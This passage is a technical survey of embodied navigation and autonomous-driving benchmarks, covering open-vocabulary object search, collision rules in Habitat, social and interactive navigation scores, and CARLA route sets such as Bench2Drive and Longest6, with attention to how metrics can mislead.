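HM3D-OVON is an open-vocabulary test, so the agent may have to find objects whose names were never goals in its training. *FOM-Nav* divides the benchmark's 379 categories into 280 that appear in training, 50 synonyms of these and 49 new ones. When Liu and colleagues compared several systems on familiar and new categories, DAgRL, a trained baseline, fell from 44.8% to 21.0%, and their own system fell from 60.4% to 53.9%. VLFM, which has no training on the task, scored 40.0% and 39.0%. The test therefore measures how much of an agent's skill depends on the words it trained with, which a six-category test cannot measure.

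A large vocabulary also makes labelling harder. *EffiNav* attributes some of its failures to confusion between an ordinary lamp and a table lamp, or between a kitchen cabinet and a bathroom cabinet. Different people labelled similar objects differently, and the official rule accepts only the exact name, so if the goal is a couch, stopping at one labelled "sofa" counts as a failure. Liu and colleagues merged 2,408 label names into 540 classes to correct this.

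They also ran their exploring program, which uses the goals' true positions once it gets near them, on the new categories. It succeeded in 72% of all episodes under the official rule and in 96% of the cleaned set under the corrected rule. A score of about 54% on the official test is therefore closer to the practical limit than it looks. The correction also raised better agents' scores more, since they make more valid stops that the official rule can reject.

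Multi-goal tests measure memory. An agent that passed a sink while looking for a bed should be able to go straight back to it when the sink becomes the goal. *Beyond Episodic Recall* (2026) uses two such tests, GOAT-Bench and HM3D-MFMON. In GOAT-Bench, the agent must find 5 to 10 objects, each specified by category, description or photograph. HM3D-MFMON has 927 episodes, each with three objects to find in a fixed order, and 288 of the episodes require the agent to change floors.

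Sequence success counts only episodes in which the agent finds every object, while partial success is the average share of objects found. An agent that finds two of three scores 0 on the first measure and 0.67 on the second. Because one miss fails the whole sequence, an agent that finds each object 80% of the time, independently of the others, completes a three-object sequence 51% of the time and a ten-object sequence 11% of the time.

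Embodied question answering scores an agent on questions about what it saw along the way instead of on stopping at an object. *Answering Without Arriving* (Garg, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested a vision-language model that failed to reach its target in all 200 episodes but still answered 45.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The same model scored 45.4% without any images and 57.4% with images from the correct route, while random guessing would have given about 33%. Most of its correct answers therefore came from the wording of the questions and choices, and the answer score alone would not have shown that the agent never arrived.

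## Collisions, movable objects and people

Neither success rate nor SPL includes a term for collisions, so how a collision affects either score depends on how the simulator handles a move into an obstacle.

### Sliding and blocking

Habitat checks the end point of each forward step against its navigation mesh. If the point is on the mesh, the agent moves there. If it is inside a wall or a table, the result depends on whether sliding is on. With sliding on, the simulator shifts the end point back onto the mesh, so the agent glides along the obstacle. With sliding off, it rejects the step, and the agent stays at or near its starting position. Turns work the same way in both cases.

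Suppose an agent has to go down a straight 10 m corridor but is touching the right-hand wall and heading 10 degrees into it. If the simulator lets the agent slide, each 0.25 m step moves it 0.25 × cos 10° = 0.246 m along the wall, so it reaches the end in 41 steps instead of 40. It has travelled 10 m, so its SPL is 1, although it scraped the wall at every step. At 45 degrees to the wall it would need 57 steps and still score 1. If the simulator blocks the agent instead, it stays at the point of contact. If it then keeps choosing to go forward because its view has not changed, it runs out of actions and scores 0.

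In 2020, Habitat's PointGoal competition stopped letting agents slide along obstacles and began blocking them on contact. Instruction-following tasks usually still allow sliding. Real robots do not slide along furniture, which is one reason simulated scores may not carry over to them.

### Contact in successful episodes

Instruction following, also called vision-and-language navigation, means following a written description of a route. In the earliest version, agents jumped between fixed viewpoints, so they could not hit anything. The continuous version runs in Habitat, where the agent moves through Matterport3D's buildings in small steps and turns. The agent succeeds if it stops within 3 m of the goal, measured along the floor, in at most 500 actions.

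Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, rerun published agents on this task and record their collisions. Their benchmark, VLN-SAFE, dates from October 2026. It uses Habitat's own collision signal, which switches on whenever the navigation mesh shortens a forward step. A successful episode with at least one such step is a dirty success, and one without any is a clean success. The central measure is the dirty-success rate:

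$$\text{Dirty-success rate} = \frac{\text{successful episodes with contact}}{\text{all successful episodes}}$$

The six agents are of three kinds. Seq2Seq and CMA, both from 2020, are neural networks with a memory. StreamVLN and OmniNav are newer models that turn images and text directly into movements. ETPNav and ETP-R1 build a graph of the places they have seen and plan on it. Each agent attempted the same 1,839 episodes under both rules, without retraining. In the table, clean success is the share of all episodes that succeeded without contact, which can be calculated from the success rate and the dirty-success rate.

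| Agent | Success, sliding (%) | Dirty-success rate, sliding (%) | Clean success, sliding (%) | Success, blocking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5 | 56.8 | 29.2 | 31.4 |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6 | 41.7 | 37.7 | 50.5 |
| ETPNav | 56.9 | 40.2 | 34.0 | 41.5 |
| StreamVLN | 56.0 | 38.5 | 34.4 | 27.7 |
| CMA | 30.2 | 40.9 | 17.8 | 12.1 |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1 | 41.5 | 12.9 | 10.4 |

With sliding enabled, between 38.5% and 56.8% of successful episodes included contact, depending on the agent. OmniNav had the highest success rate but also the highest share of successes with contact, so it drops to fourth place when only contact-free successes count. The newer agents succeed two to three times as often as Seq2Seq, but their successes are about as likely to include a collision. On RxR-CE, which has a different set of instructions, longer routes and a different agent body, 79.1% of ETP-R1's successes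 and 78.3% of ETPNav's included contact.

Contact often began well before the agent reached the goal. Across the six agents, the median first contact came 32% to 46% of the way through the episode. In its dirty successes, ETP-R1 collided on 5.0 steps on average.

Switching from sliding to blocking lowered success by 11.7 points for Seq2Seq and by 36.1 points for OmniNav, with the other agents in between. OmniNav fell from first to third, behind ETP-R1 and ETPNav. Agents got stuck at some point in about 5% of episodes under sliding and in 43.4% to 70.5% under blocking. Only three of the papers that Pham and colleagues surveyed state which rule they used.

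Collisions probably do not explain the whole drop. Among episodes that succeeded under sliding, 44% to 91% of those with collisions failed under blocking, but so did 11% to 42% of those without. The rule has no effect on an episode without collisions, so these failures suggest that some agents behave differently from one run to the next.

Some software infers a collision when the agent commands a forward step but doesn't move, instead of reading Habitat's collision signal. Pham and colleagues tested this method with a threshold of a tenth of a millimetre. It detects an agent that is stuck, but under sliding it missed 77.7% to 87.6% of the episodes that contained contact, because a sliding agent keeps moving. For ETP-R1, it gave a dirty-success rate of 6.4% instead of 41.7%.

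Habitat's collision signal records that the map's edge shortened a step, but not the force or speed of the contact, so brushing a curtain counts the same as walking straight into a glass cabinet. It also doesn't detect people or objects that are missing from the map.

### Fewer collisions for the same score

Pham and colleagues also built a guard, a small program that sits between an agent and the simulator and needs no training. Before each forward step, it checks whether the depth images show anything within 5 cm of where the agent's body would end up, and whether an earlier step from the same position and heading failed to move the agent. If either is true, the guard turns the agent to the nearest clear heading, moves it one step forward and returns control to it.

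Under blocking, the guard removed 62% to 98% of collision steps and raised the success rates of five agents by 6.9 to 29.3 points, mostly by freeing agents that had been stuck. Under sliding, it removed 58% to 88% of collision steps from four agents. Their clean success rose by 4.1 to 12.4 points, but their success rates, the usual measure, changed by less than one point.

Many of the remaining collisions were also avoidable. When the team replaced the guard's checks with Habitat's own navigation mesh, ETP-R1 succeeded in 62.6% of episodes under blocking and succeeded cleanly in 61.3%.

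Whether the guard reduces collisions also depends on how they are counted. Under blocking, it cut ETPNav's collision steps from 21.1 to 3.0 per episode but raised its separate collision events from 2.15 to 2.51, because a long press against one wall became several short touches. Pham and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both numbers and whether the sliding or blocking rule was used.

### Collisions while the model is thinking

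Habitat pauses while an agent computes its next action, which is harmless in an empty building but not on a busy street. *RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, October 2026) introduces an outdoor benchmark in which the world can keep moving during that time. It does not use Habitat or CARLA. A simulated delivery robot follows 36 routes across five city maps, among pedestrians, vehicles and movable objects. At each decision, a vision-language model receives recent camera images and picks one of 16 actions, such as moving 2 m forward, turning 30 degrees or waiting a second.

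The benchmark reports success, which means reaching the destination, and safe success, which also requires no collisions, no contact with trip, oil or water hazards, and no traffic violations, such as crossing without a walk signal.

Xu and colleagues call a collision passive if it happens while the model is responding and active if it happens while the robot is acting. They ran eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on all 36 routes at the highest density of people and traffic, both with and without freezing the world while the model responded.

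| | World pauses | World keeps moving |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Safe success rate | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per episode | 3.31 | 40.68 |
| Passive collisions per episode | 0 | 34.31 |

In the moving world, the success rate was slightly higher than in the paused one, but only two of 288 episodes were safe successes. Of the models, Inkling had the fewest collisions in the paused world and Fable had the fewest in the moving one.

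Raising the models' reasoning effort above the default did not help. Active collisions fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9 per episode, but passive ones rose from 34.3 to 56.1. Between medium and higher effort, Fable's progress per decision rose from 1.69 m to 1.88 m, but its response time rose from 5.8 to 51.9 seconds.

The simulator can count one long contact several times, so 40.68 collisions may be fewer than 40 separate accidents. The pedestrians follow scripts, and real ones would probably walk around a stationary robot more often. The instructions also differed between the two conditions, since the models were told whether the world would pause for them. These points affect the size of the gap more than its direction, because a frozen world rules out passive collisions.

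Training can reduce the collisions. Xu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on recorded drives by an expert program and on its own attempts. On new maps, with a fixed delay of three seconds per decision, it had 2.0 collisions per 100 m and a success rate of 87.5%, compared with 17.8 collisions and 25.0% for the same model without this training.

### When pushing is allowed

VLN-SAFE and RT-SAFE count contact as a fault. In a cluttered home, however, nudging a toy out of the way can be better than a long detour. The *Interactive Gibson Benchmark (iGibson 0.5)* (2019) introduced interactive navigation, in which the robot may push objects aside to reach its goal. It argues that measures based on collisions are too restrictive for this task and replaces them with the Interactive Navigation Score (INS):

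$$\text{INS} = \alpha P + (1-\alpha)E$$

P is path efficiency, which equals SPL for one episode. E is effort efficiency, which is 1 if the robot disturbs nothing and decreases as the robot displaces more mass and applies more force to objects. The weight α sets the balance between P and E. The rules of Stanford's *iGibson Challenge 2022* (2022) use a plain average of the two, so α is 0.5.

Suppose a box blocks an 8 m route and the way around it is 16 m long. A robot that pushes the box aside, with an effort efficiency of 0.9, scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. One that takes the detour without touching anything scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. Pushing a full bookcase instead would give a much lower effort efficiency, and the detour could score higher.

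Only the path term of the INS depends on success. A robot that drives one metre across an empty floor and gives up has a path efficiency of 0 and an effort efficiency of 1, so it scores 0.5. *Benchmarking Augmentation Methods for Learning Robust Navigation Agents* (Yokoyama, Luo et al., 2021) reports scores only slightly higher for working agents, which were trained in Habitat and tested on interactive navigation in iGibson. One succeeded in 61.2% of episodes, with an SPL of 0.155 and an effort efficiency of 0.928, which gives an INS of 0.542. Another succeeded in only 52.4% and had an INS of 0.527. The effort term supplies most of both scores, so they differ by only 0.015 although the success rates differ by 8.8 percentage points.

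The same team won the interactive track of the 2021 iGibson Challenge, with a success rate of 31%. Its agent trained in Habitat, where furniture could not move, so it learned to go around large objects and never practised pushing them. Its rewards came only from an ordinary PointGoal task, and the training scenes included moving pedestrians as extra obstacles. According to the organisers, 71% of interactive episodes across all entries failed because time ran out. Winning the track was therefore weak evidence of skill at moving obstacles. In the 2022 edition, all objects had realistic weights, so the robot could push some aside but not others. The organisers also scattered extra shoes and toys near the shortest route.

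*Bench-NPIN* (2025), a later benchmark for robots that push objects without grasping them, reports efficiency and interaction effort as separate scores. In its example, the shortest path has the best efficiency score, 0.86, but an effort score of only 0.56 because the robot hits many objects. Averaging the two scores could make this path look the same as one with moderate scores on both.

### Moving people

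The iGibson challenges also had a social navigation track, a PointGoal task among simulated pedestrians. In the 2022 challenge, ORCA, a crowd collision-avoidance algorithm, steers the pedestrians towards random destinations. It takes the robot's position into account, so they will not walk straight into the robot, but they do not yield to it. If the robot comes within 0.3 m of a pedestrian, the episode ends as a failure. Between 0.3 m and 0.5 m, the robot loses points but the episode continues.

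The score is the average of two measures. Success weighted by time length (STL) is the time an ORCA-controlled agent needs to reach the goal divided by the time the robot takes, capped at 1. It is 0 if the robot fails. Personal space compliance (PSC) is the share of time steps in which the robot keeps at least 0.5 m from every pedestrian. A robot that reaches the goal in twice the ORCA agent's time and keeps its distance in 90% of time steps scores (0.5 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.70.

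One reason Stanford gives for measuring time instead of distance is that a robot could get a perfect SPL by standing still until all the pedestrians had gone, then taking the shortest route. STL removes that advantage. But PSC does not depend on success, so a robot that waits in a quiet corner for the whole episode can still score about 0.5, as it can under the INS.

Yokoyama and colleagues list a top five for the 2021 social track, whose entries succeeded in 25% to 28% of episodes. According to the organisers, 63% of social episodes across all entries failed because time ran out.

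*Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023) added animated human figures to the simulator and set a different task, in which the robot has to find and follow one. The figure walks between random points in an artist-made home, and the robot has to stay 1 to 2 m away while facing it. The robot has a depth camera and a detector that shows whether the figure is in view, and it always receives the figure's exact distance and direction. A collision with the figure ends the episode.

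The paper uses four measures. Finding success is the share of episodes in which the robot reaches the figure. A second measure, SPS, weights that success by speed, in the same way as SPL but with steps instead of metres. Collision rate is the share of episodes that end in a collision. The following rate is

$$F=\frac{w}{\max(E-l,\ w)}$$

where E is the maximum length of the episode in steps, l is the smallest number of steps in which a perfectly informed robot could find the figure, and w is the number of steps that the robot spends following correctly. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, the figure can be found in 200, and the robot follows it for 400, the following rate is 400 / 800 = 0.5.

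Puig and colleagues tested a hand-written program with a complete map of the home and a trained agent without one. The program found the simulated person in every episode and the agent in 97%. Their collision rates were 0.52 and 0.51, so about half of the episodes ended with the robot hitting the person it was following. The finding rates alone would make the task look nearly solved. The team also reports that the trained agent learned to back away and make room in narrow spaces, but its collision rate was almost the same as the program's.

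*Following the Human Thread in Social Navigation* (2024) adds a stricter measure, episode success, which requires the robot to find the person and follow at a safe distance for a set number of steps. It also describes a backup-yield rate, which is how often the robot reverses or gives way when a person is near.

Scores also depend on how the simulated people behave. *Robots Ask the Way* (2026) extends Habitat 3.0 to several people, who have a 25% chance of ignoring the robot for the entire episode. These people can walk into the robot, so it has to learn to yield. Real people are often more helpful. In a separate test by Puig and colleagues, 30 volunteers controlled the human figure and worked with a robot to tidy a simulated home. The volunteers changed their plans to suit the robot or moved out of its way, and the pairs completed every episode. The robots still collided with the figure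 in 12% to 13% of episodes.

### Why politeness has no agreed score

*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) reports that the field has no agreed definition of social navigation. It proposes eight principles: safety, comfort, legibility (making the robot's goals easy to understand), politeness, following social norms, understanding others, taking the initiative, and suiting the context. Context determines how much weight the other seven get. A robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor may be less polite, and a delivery robot should arguably keep farther from people than a guide robot, so any fixed formula for politeness would be wrong in some settings.

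Distance is the easiest part to measure, but benchmarks use different limits. Francis and colleagues draw on personal-space research that puts the intimate zone within 0.45 m and the personal zone within 1.2 m. iGibson's limit is 0.5 m, close to the intimate zone, while OmniNavBench, a 2026 benchmark, uses 1.2 m. A robot that passes someone at 0.8 m therefore meets iGibson's limit but not OmniNavBench's, which no robot could meet while passing someone in a narrow corridor.

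Distance also leaves out much of what people would call polite. Francis and colleagues distinguish physical politeness, such as not cutting someone off, from communication, such as saying "excuse me", which a record of positions doesn't include. Whether the robot's behaviour was annoying depends on the person. Möller, Furnari and colleagues (2021) note in *A Survey on Human-aware Robot Navigation* that researchers judge human-robot interaction subjectively and by differing criteria, which makes shared evaluations difficult. Caution can also be inconsiderate, as when a robot waits at a doorway for a person who is waiting for it.

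### One score or two

The main argument for including contact in the success criterion is that readers rank agents by the headline score. In 2018, Anderson and colleagues asked papers to report contact, but few do. The guard experiments show that when sliding is allowed, avoiding collisions does not raise an agent's success rate. If success required a run without collisions, OmniNav would lose its lead in the table above.

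A separate contact measure can also favor an agent that makes little progress. *Beyond Isolation* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces OmniNavBench and reports a Social Intrusion Index, the share of steps that the robot spends within 1.2 m of a person. The paper tests four models on instructions that combine several navigation tasks. On a four-legged robot, Uni-NaVid had the worst index, 18.5% against 2.9% to 5.7% for the others, but it also made the most progress on its tasks. A robot that gets further may meet more people, and none of the four models completed more than 9% of its episodes.

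The argument for separate numbers is that a combined score requires deciding how bad each contact is, which depends on the task. Pushing a shoe aside is sensible in interactive navigation, but bumping into a person is not. A fixed weight can go wrong, as in the INS, which gives half marks for doing nothing. A strict rule avoids weights but discards detail. Safe success is 0.7% in RT-SAFE's moving world, so it can hardly rank eight models, whereas collisions per episode can.

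Reporting clean success next to ordinary success, with collision steps and events listed separately, addresses most of these objections. The difference between the two rates shows how many successes involved contact, and the counts show how much contact there was. Papers still need to define contact in a way that suits the task and state the sliding or blocking rule. Driving benchmarks have mostly used a single number for ranking. CARLA's driving score, for example, multiplies route completion by a penalty factor that shrinks with each collision.

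## City driving in CARLA: towns, routes and scenarios

In CARLA, other cars pull out, pedestrians step into the road and traffic lights change while the agent drives, so a car can follow its route exactly and still crash because it reached a junction two seconds too early. The agent also has to follow traffic rules, such as keeping to its lane and stopping at stop signs, while an agent in a scanned house has no such rules. But CARLA's streets are computer models, whereas Gibson's buildings and most of Habitat's are 3D scans of real places.

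### A drawn city with scripted traffic

CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, software that draws 3D worlds and calculates their physics for video games. Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe the first release, in 2017, as having a library of 40 buildings, 16 vehicle models and 50 animated pedestrians. Artists built Town 1, with 2.9 km of road, and Town 2, with 1.4 km, by laying out roads, placing houses, plants and traffic signs by hand, and marking where cars and people could appear. Later versions added more towns.

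Scripts control the traffic. In the 2017 version, cars keep to their lanes, obey lights and speed limits, and choose a direction at each junction. Pedestrians follow a map that favours pavements and crossings over the rest of the road, so they mostly walk where they should but can cross anywhere. Cars and pedestrians try to avoid each other. If a car hits a pedestrian, the simulator deletes the pedestrian and soon adds another one elsewhere.

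The simulator also offered 18 combinations of weather and light, from clear midday to hard rain at sunset. A researcher can run the same trip in sun and in rain, which is not possible with a scan. Because artists built the town from separate objects, CARLA can automatically label every pixel as road, pavement, vehicle and so on, whereas crowd workers had to label Matterport3D's scans by hand. But a city built by artists contains only what they thought to include, and its traffic does only what the scripts allow.

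The agent is given a route to follow. In 2017, the route planner gave directions at junctions but, unlike a satnav, no distances or road shapes. The CARLA Leaderboard describes each route in GPS-style coordinates, map coordinates or instructions. Many recent agents steer by target points, a sparse series of GPS positions along the route.

Target points can also cause accidents. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, found that their baseline agent, TFv5, steered hard towards a target point in the next lane even when the way was blocked. It had learned to rely too much on the point and too little on the traffic. The team changed where the target point enters the network, then gave the agent the previous, current and next points instead of one. Together these changes raised its driving score from 34 to 42 on Longest6 v2, a set of long routes, and from 85 to 89 on Bench2Drive's short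 routes.

### The 2017 benchmark

Dosovitskiy and colleagues set four tasks of rising difficulty. In the first, the destination is straight ahead on an empty road. The second adds one turn. In the third, the destination can be anywhere in town, and the fourth adds cars and pedestrians. The average trip in Town 1 grows from 200 m in the first task to 770 m in the last two, and in Town 2 from 100 m to 360 m. Each driving system attempted 25 episodes for every combination of task, town and weather group. Four of the six weather conditions appeared in training. The other two, a cloudy day and soft rain at sunset, appeared only in testing.

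The rules were lenient, and drivers could ignore speed limits and red lights.

The team compared three kinds of driver:

- The modular pipeline used one network to mark road, lane markings and obstacles in the camera image. Hand-written rules then chose a path, and a standard controller followed it at about 20 km/h.
- The imitation learner copied about 14 hours of recorded driving. The paper's main text describes the drivers as human, but its supplement attributes 80% of the demonstrations to an automated driver that knew the true positions of other road users.
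- The reinforcement learner drove for the equivalent of 12 days. It earned reward for speed and progress and lost reward for collisions and for leaving its lane.

The table shows the percentage of successful episodes in the four familiar weathers. The first number in each cell is for Town 1, where the drivers trained, and the second is for Town 2.

| Task | Modular pipeline | Imitation | Reinforcement |
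|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 98 / 92 | 95 / 97 | 89 / 74 |
| One turn | 82 / 61 | 89 / 59 | 34 / 12 |
| Anywhere in town | 80 / 24 | 86 / 40 | 14 / 3 |
| Anywhere, with traffic | 77 / 24 | 83 / 38 | 7 / 2 |

Adding traffic hardly changed the results. The imitation learner's success rate in Town 2 fell from 40% to 38%, and the modular pipeline's did not fall. This is partly because a driver that hit other cars still succeeded if it reached the destination in time.

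In Town 2, the modular pipeline succeeded in 44% of trips with traffic when the weather was also unfamiliar, compared with 24% in familiar weather. The team found that the pipeline's image network happened to work better in the two test weathers. With so few weathers, a result can depend on which ones the designers picked.

The team also measured how far each driver travelled between infractions on the hardest task. The table gives the distances in kilometres, first for Town 1 and then for Town 2.

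| Infraction | Modular pipeline | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in the opposite lane | 10.2 / 0.45 | 33.4 / 1.12 | 0.18 / 0.23 |
| Driving on the pavement | 18.3 / 0.46 | 12.9 / 0.76 | 0.75 / 0.43 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 10.0 / 0.44 | 5.38 / 0.40 | 0.42 / 0.23 |
| Hitting a car | 16.4 / 0.51 | 3.26 / 0.59 | 0.58 / 0.41 |
| Hitting a pedestrian | 18.9 / 1.40 | 6.35 / 1.88 | 17.8 / 2.55 |

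In Town 1, the imitation learner had a higher success rate than the modular pipeline, 83% against 77%, but it collided more often. Counting all three kinds of collision, the imitation learner had about 0.65 per kilometre and the pipeline 0.21. With an average trip of 770 m, that is one collision every two trips for the imitation learner and one every six for the pipeline. In Town 2, the imitation learner had almost five collisions per kilometre, or about 1.7 on a trip of average length there.

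The reinforcement learner hit pedestrians less often than the imitation learner in both towns, and least often of the three agents in Town 2, although it drove worst in almost every other respect. Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest that this may be because its training penalized such collisions heavily.

### From trips to staged dangers

In 2019, Felipe Codevilla, who had helped build CARLA, and three colleagues introduced a stricter benchmark called NoCrash. It uses the same two towns, but an episode fails as soon as a collision exceeds a set force. Its three tasks have the same starts and destinations and differ only in traffic, which is absent, regular or dense. NoCrash records red-light violations but does not end the episode for them. It tests whether an agent can avoid crashing as traffic increases, but all of the danger comes from ordinary traffic.

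The CARLA team's Leaderboard 1.0, which opened in 2020, added staged hazard scenarios. Each car follows a fixed route, and the software triggers scenarios at certain points, such as a pedestrian running into the road. The scenarios come from a catalogue of typical pre-crash situations compiled by NHTSA, the US road safety agency. The leaderboard also introduced penalties for running red lights and stop signs.

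The official test routes were hidden and each team had limited computing time on them, so researchers needed a public test for everyday comparisons. A group in Tübingen built one, Longest6, from the six longest public routes in each of six towns. The current version, Longest6 v2, runs under the newer Leaderboard software. *CLEAR* reports that each route has 5 to 21 dangerous scenarios of seven types, with fast background traffic. The benchmark tests whether an agent can keep driving well for one or two kilometres while repeatedly facing fairly simple dangers.

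Leaderboard 2.0 made the routes much longer and the scenarios more varied. Nguyen and colleagues count 38 types of scenario and roughly 100 scenarios on each validation route, while *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives 39 types. The types include merging onto a motorway, getting through a roundabout and giving way to an ambulance. Version 2.1 kept the same routes and scenarios.

| Route set | Routes | Average length | Total distance | What it mainly tests |
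|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest6 v2 | 36 | about 1.5 km | about 54 km | Steady driving through repeated dangers in known towns |
| Leaderboard 2.0 validation | 20 | 12.4 km | about 248 km | Long drives with many kinds of danger in an unfamiliar town |
| Bench2Drive | 220 | 150 m | about 33 km | One danger at a time, in 44 kinds |

### Why short routes took over

Jia and colleagues built Bench2Drive after concluding that scores on long routes were too noisy. Chance events add up over a long drive, and each violation sharply lowers the driving score, so two runs of the same agent can get very different scores. Bench2Drive instead uses 220 short routes with one scenario each, five for each of 44 kinds of scenario, set in different places and weathers.

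Nguyen and colleagues found that scores were noisier on Longest6 v2 than on Bench2Drive. They trained each agent three times and tested each copy once. TFv5's driving score was 23 on Longest6 v2, with a spread of 4 points between copies, and 83.5 on Bench2Drive, with a spread of 0.3. The spread comes from both the training and the test drive, and on Longest6 v2 it was large enough to hide a real improvement of a few points.

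Long routes also make it hard to tell weak agents apart. Suppose one agent handles each scenario correctly 90% of the time and another 95% of the time. On a route with 100 scenarios, the chance of a faultless drive is about 0.003% for the first and 0.6% for the second, so over 20 such routes neither would probably complete one without a fault. On 220 routes with one scenario each, the first would complete about 198 without a fault and the second about 209. A car that gets stuck early on a long route also never reaches the later scenarios, so the test doesn't measure how it would handle them.

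Because each route has only one scenario, a failure also indicates its cause. Bench2Drive groups its scenarios into five skills. *BLUE* reports that its agent succeeded in 93% of emergency-braking routes, 80% of overtaking routes and 50% of routes where it had to give way. Nearly all the agents it compares have giving-way scores that are multiples of 10%, which suggests that only about ten routes test this skill. If so, one more success would raise an agent's giving-way score by about ten points.

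Bench2Drive also supplies training data. Before it, most groups collected their own, so nobody could tell whether a better score came from a better method or better recordings. Its standard set has 1,000 clips of Think2Drive, a privileged agent trained with reinforcement learning. Many groups still train on other data, often recordings of PDM-Lite, a scripted driver that computes its actions from the true positions of everything around it.

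The ranking of agents changes when they are grouped by the expert they learned from. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) groups scores this way. The best agent trained on the standard data has a driving score of 89.2, and the best one trained on a PDM-Lite-style expert has 94.7. One possible reason is that PDM-Lite is easier to copy. When the team ran one emergency-braking route three times, PDM-Lite drove at exactly the same speeds each time, while Think2Drive's speed varied by about 3 m/s.

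Short routes don't test whether an agent can recover from an earlier mistake or drive well for long. HiP-AD, which uses only cameras, has a driving score of 86.8 on Bench2Drive's short routes, above TFv5's 83.5. On the longer routes of Longest6 v2, it scores 7 and TFv5 scores 23. HiP-AD's training data was chosen to suit Bench2Drive, which probably explains part of the reversal, but someone choosing by Bench2Drive scores alone would still pick the worse agent for a two-kilometre drive.

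### Best results in late 2026

*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bench2Drive has become the dominant closed-loop driving benchmark, and finds faults in its comfort measure. The table compares agents that use sensors with agents that know the true positions of other road users. Success rate here is the percentage of routes the car completes without an infraction.

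| Agent | Input | Bench2Drive driving score | Bench2Drive success (%) | Longest6 v2 driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSE-Drive with AutoMoT | Camera, lidar | 97.7 | 92.7 | 52 |
| TFv6 | Cameras, lidar, radar | 95.2 | 86.8 | 62 |
| BLUE | One camera | 90.6 | 76.2 | 36 |
| CLEAR | One camera | 86.8 | 69.5 | 40 |
| PDM-Lite, scripted | True positions | 97.0 | 92.3 | 73 |
| LEAD expert, scripted | True positions, limited to what the cameras could see | 96.8 | 96.6 | 73 |
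| Think2Drive, learned | True positions | 91.9 | 85.4 | – |
| PLUTO, learned | True positions | 64.7 | 35.9 | – |

A sensor-based system now scores slightly higher on Bench2Drive than the scripted expert, PDM-Lite. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached 97.7 in November 2026, against 97.0 for PDM-Lite. The gap in success rate is one route out of 220, so the two are effectively level. The LEAD expert, which Nguyen and colleagues built by restricting PDM-Lite to information that a camera-based agent could also have, still succeeds more often than either.

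ROSE-Drive keeps an existing driving network, here AutoMoT, and adds other programs around it. A small vision-language model identifies the task from the scene, such as merging or passing an obstacle. Hand-built skills then calculate a safe speed or path, and a coordinating program continually chooses which parts to use. During a merge, the network might steer while a skill sets the speed. Once the situation is over, the skill returns control only after checking that the network is driving sensibly.

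AutoMoT alone scored 89.7 on Bench2Drive. On a subset of 62 routes, adding only the extra perception and a safety filter raised its score from 83.7 to 87.0, while the full system reached 99.8. Most of the gain therefore came from the skills and their coordination. Replacing the learned network with a rule-based planner cut the score to 71.8, so the network still mattered.

But Huang and colleagues developed ROSE-Drive partly on Bench2Drive's own routes. Coding agents studied recordings of its drives and rewrote its skills, and the team deliberately included routes on which the system did badly. On the routes kept out of this process, AutoMoT alone scored 97.6, which left almost no room for improvement, and ROSE-Drive scored 97.9. Better evidence comes from version 0.0.4 of Bench2Drive, which has 220 new routes with the same 44 kinds of scenario. Before any changes for the new routes, ROSE-Drive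 raised AutoMoT's score on them from 84.3 to 95.1.

Agents rank differently on the two versions of Bench2Drive. AutoMoT on its own led SimLingo 89.7 to 85.1 on the older routes of version 0.0.3, but trailed it 84.3 to 86.6 on the newer routes of version 0.0.4. A Bench2Drive score should therefore include its version number.

Access to true positions does not guarantee a good score. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) trained five planners on perfect information about the scene, and they scored between 41 and 65. Replacing that information with the output of a camera-based network lowered the score of the best planner, PLUTO, only from 64.7 to 61.4. Giving the camera-based agent VAD perfect information raised its score from 44.3 to 48.8. The weak part of these agents was apparently planning, not perception.

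Scores also depended on how the planners were adapted. Most of these planners came from another benchmark, nuPlan, where only 5% of lanes are longer than 100 m, compared with 22% in Bench2Drive. One planner's score rose from 37.8 to 58.8 after the team cropped long lanes to the part near the car. The low scores of the learned privileged planners are therefore weak evidence about the best such planners can do.

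### Long routes are far from solved

TFv6's 62, from December 2025, is still the best sensor-based score in the table on Longest6 v2, where the scripted experts score 73. ROSE-Drive raised AutoMoT's score from 25 to 52 without any tuning on those routes. It beats TFv6 by 2.5 points on short routes but trails it by 10 on long ones.

Claims of a record need checking against the scores of all competing agents. *BLUE* and *CLEAR*, both from mid-2026, report new state-of-the-art scores of 36 and 40 on Longest6 v2, but neither compares itself with TFv6. The public *Bench2Drive* ranking also left out TFv6 in June 2026 and had AlignDrive at the top with 89.1. Scores for the same agent can also differ widely between papers. *CLEAR* gives SimLingo 13 on Longest6 v2, with 20% of the route completed on average, while *BLUE* and Nguyen and colleagues give it 22, with 70% completed.

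The hardest public test is the Leaderboard's validation set in Town 13, where TFv6 completed 40% of the route on average and had a driving score of 3.5, compared with 83% and 36.3 for PDM-Lite. Nguyen and colleagues also use a variant of the score that adjusts the penalties for distance, on which TFv6 reached 4.0 and PDM-Lite 58.5. On 150 m routes, the two drivers score within two points of each other.

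Even PDM-Lite, which has full access to the simulator's state, fails to finish about a sixth of these routes. Its score is therefore a poor upper limit, since a better script could presumably drive further.

### Which CARLA the benchmarks use

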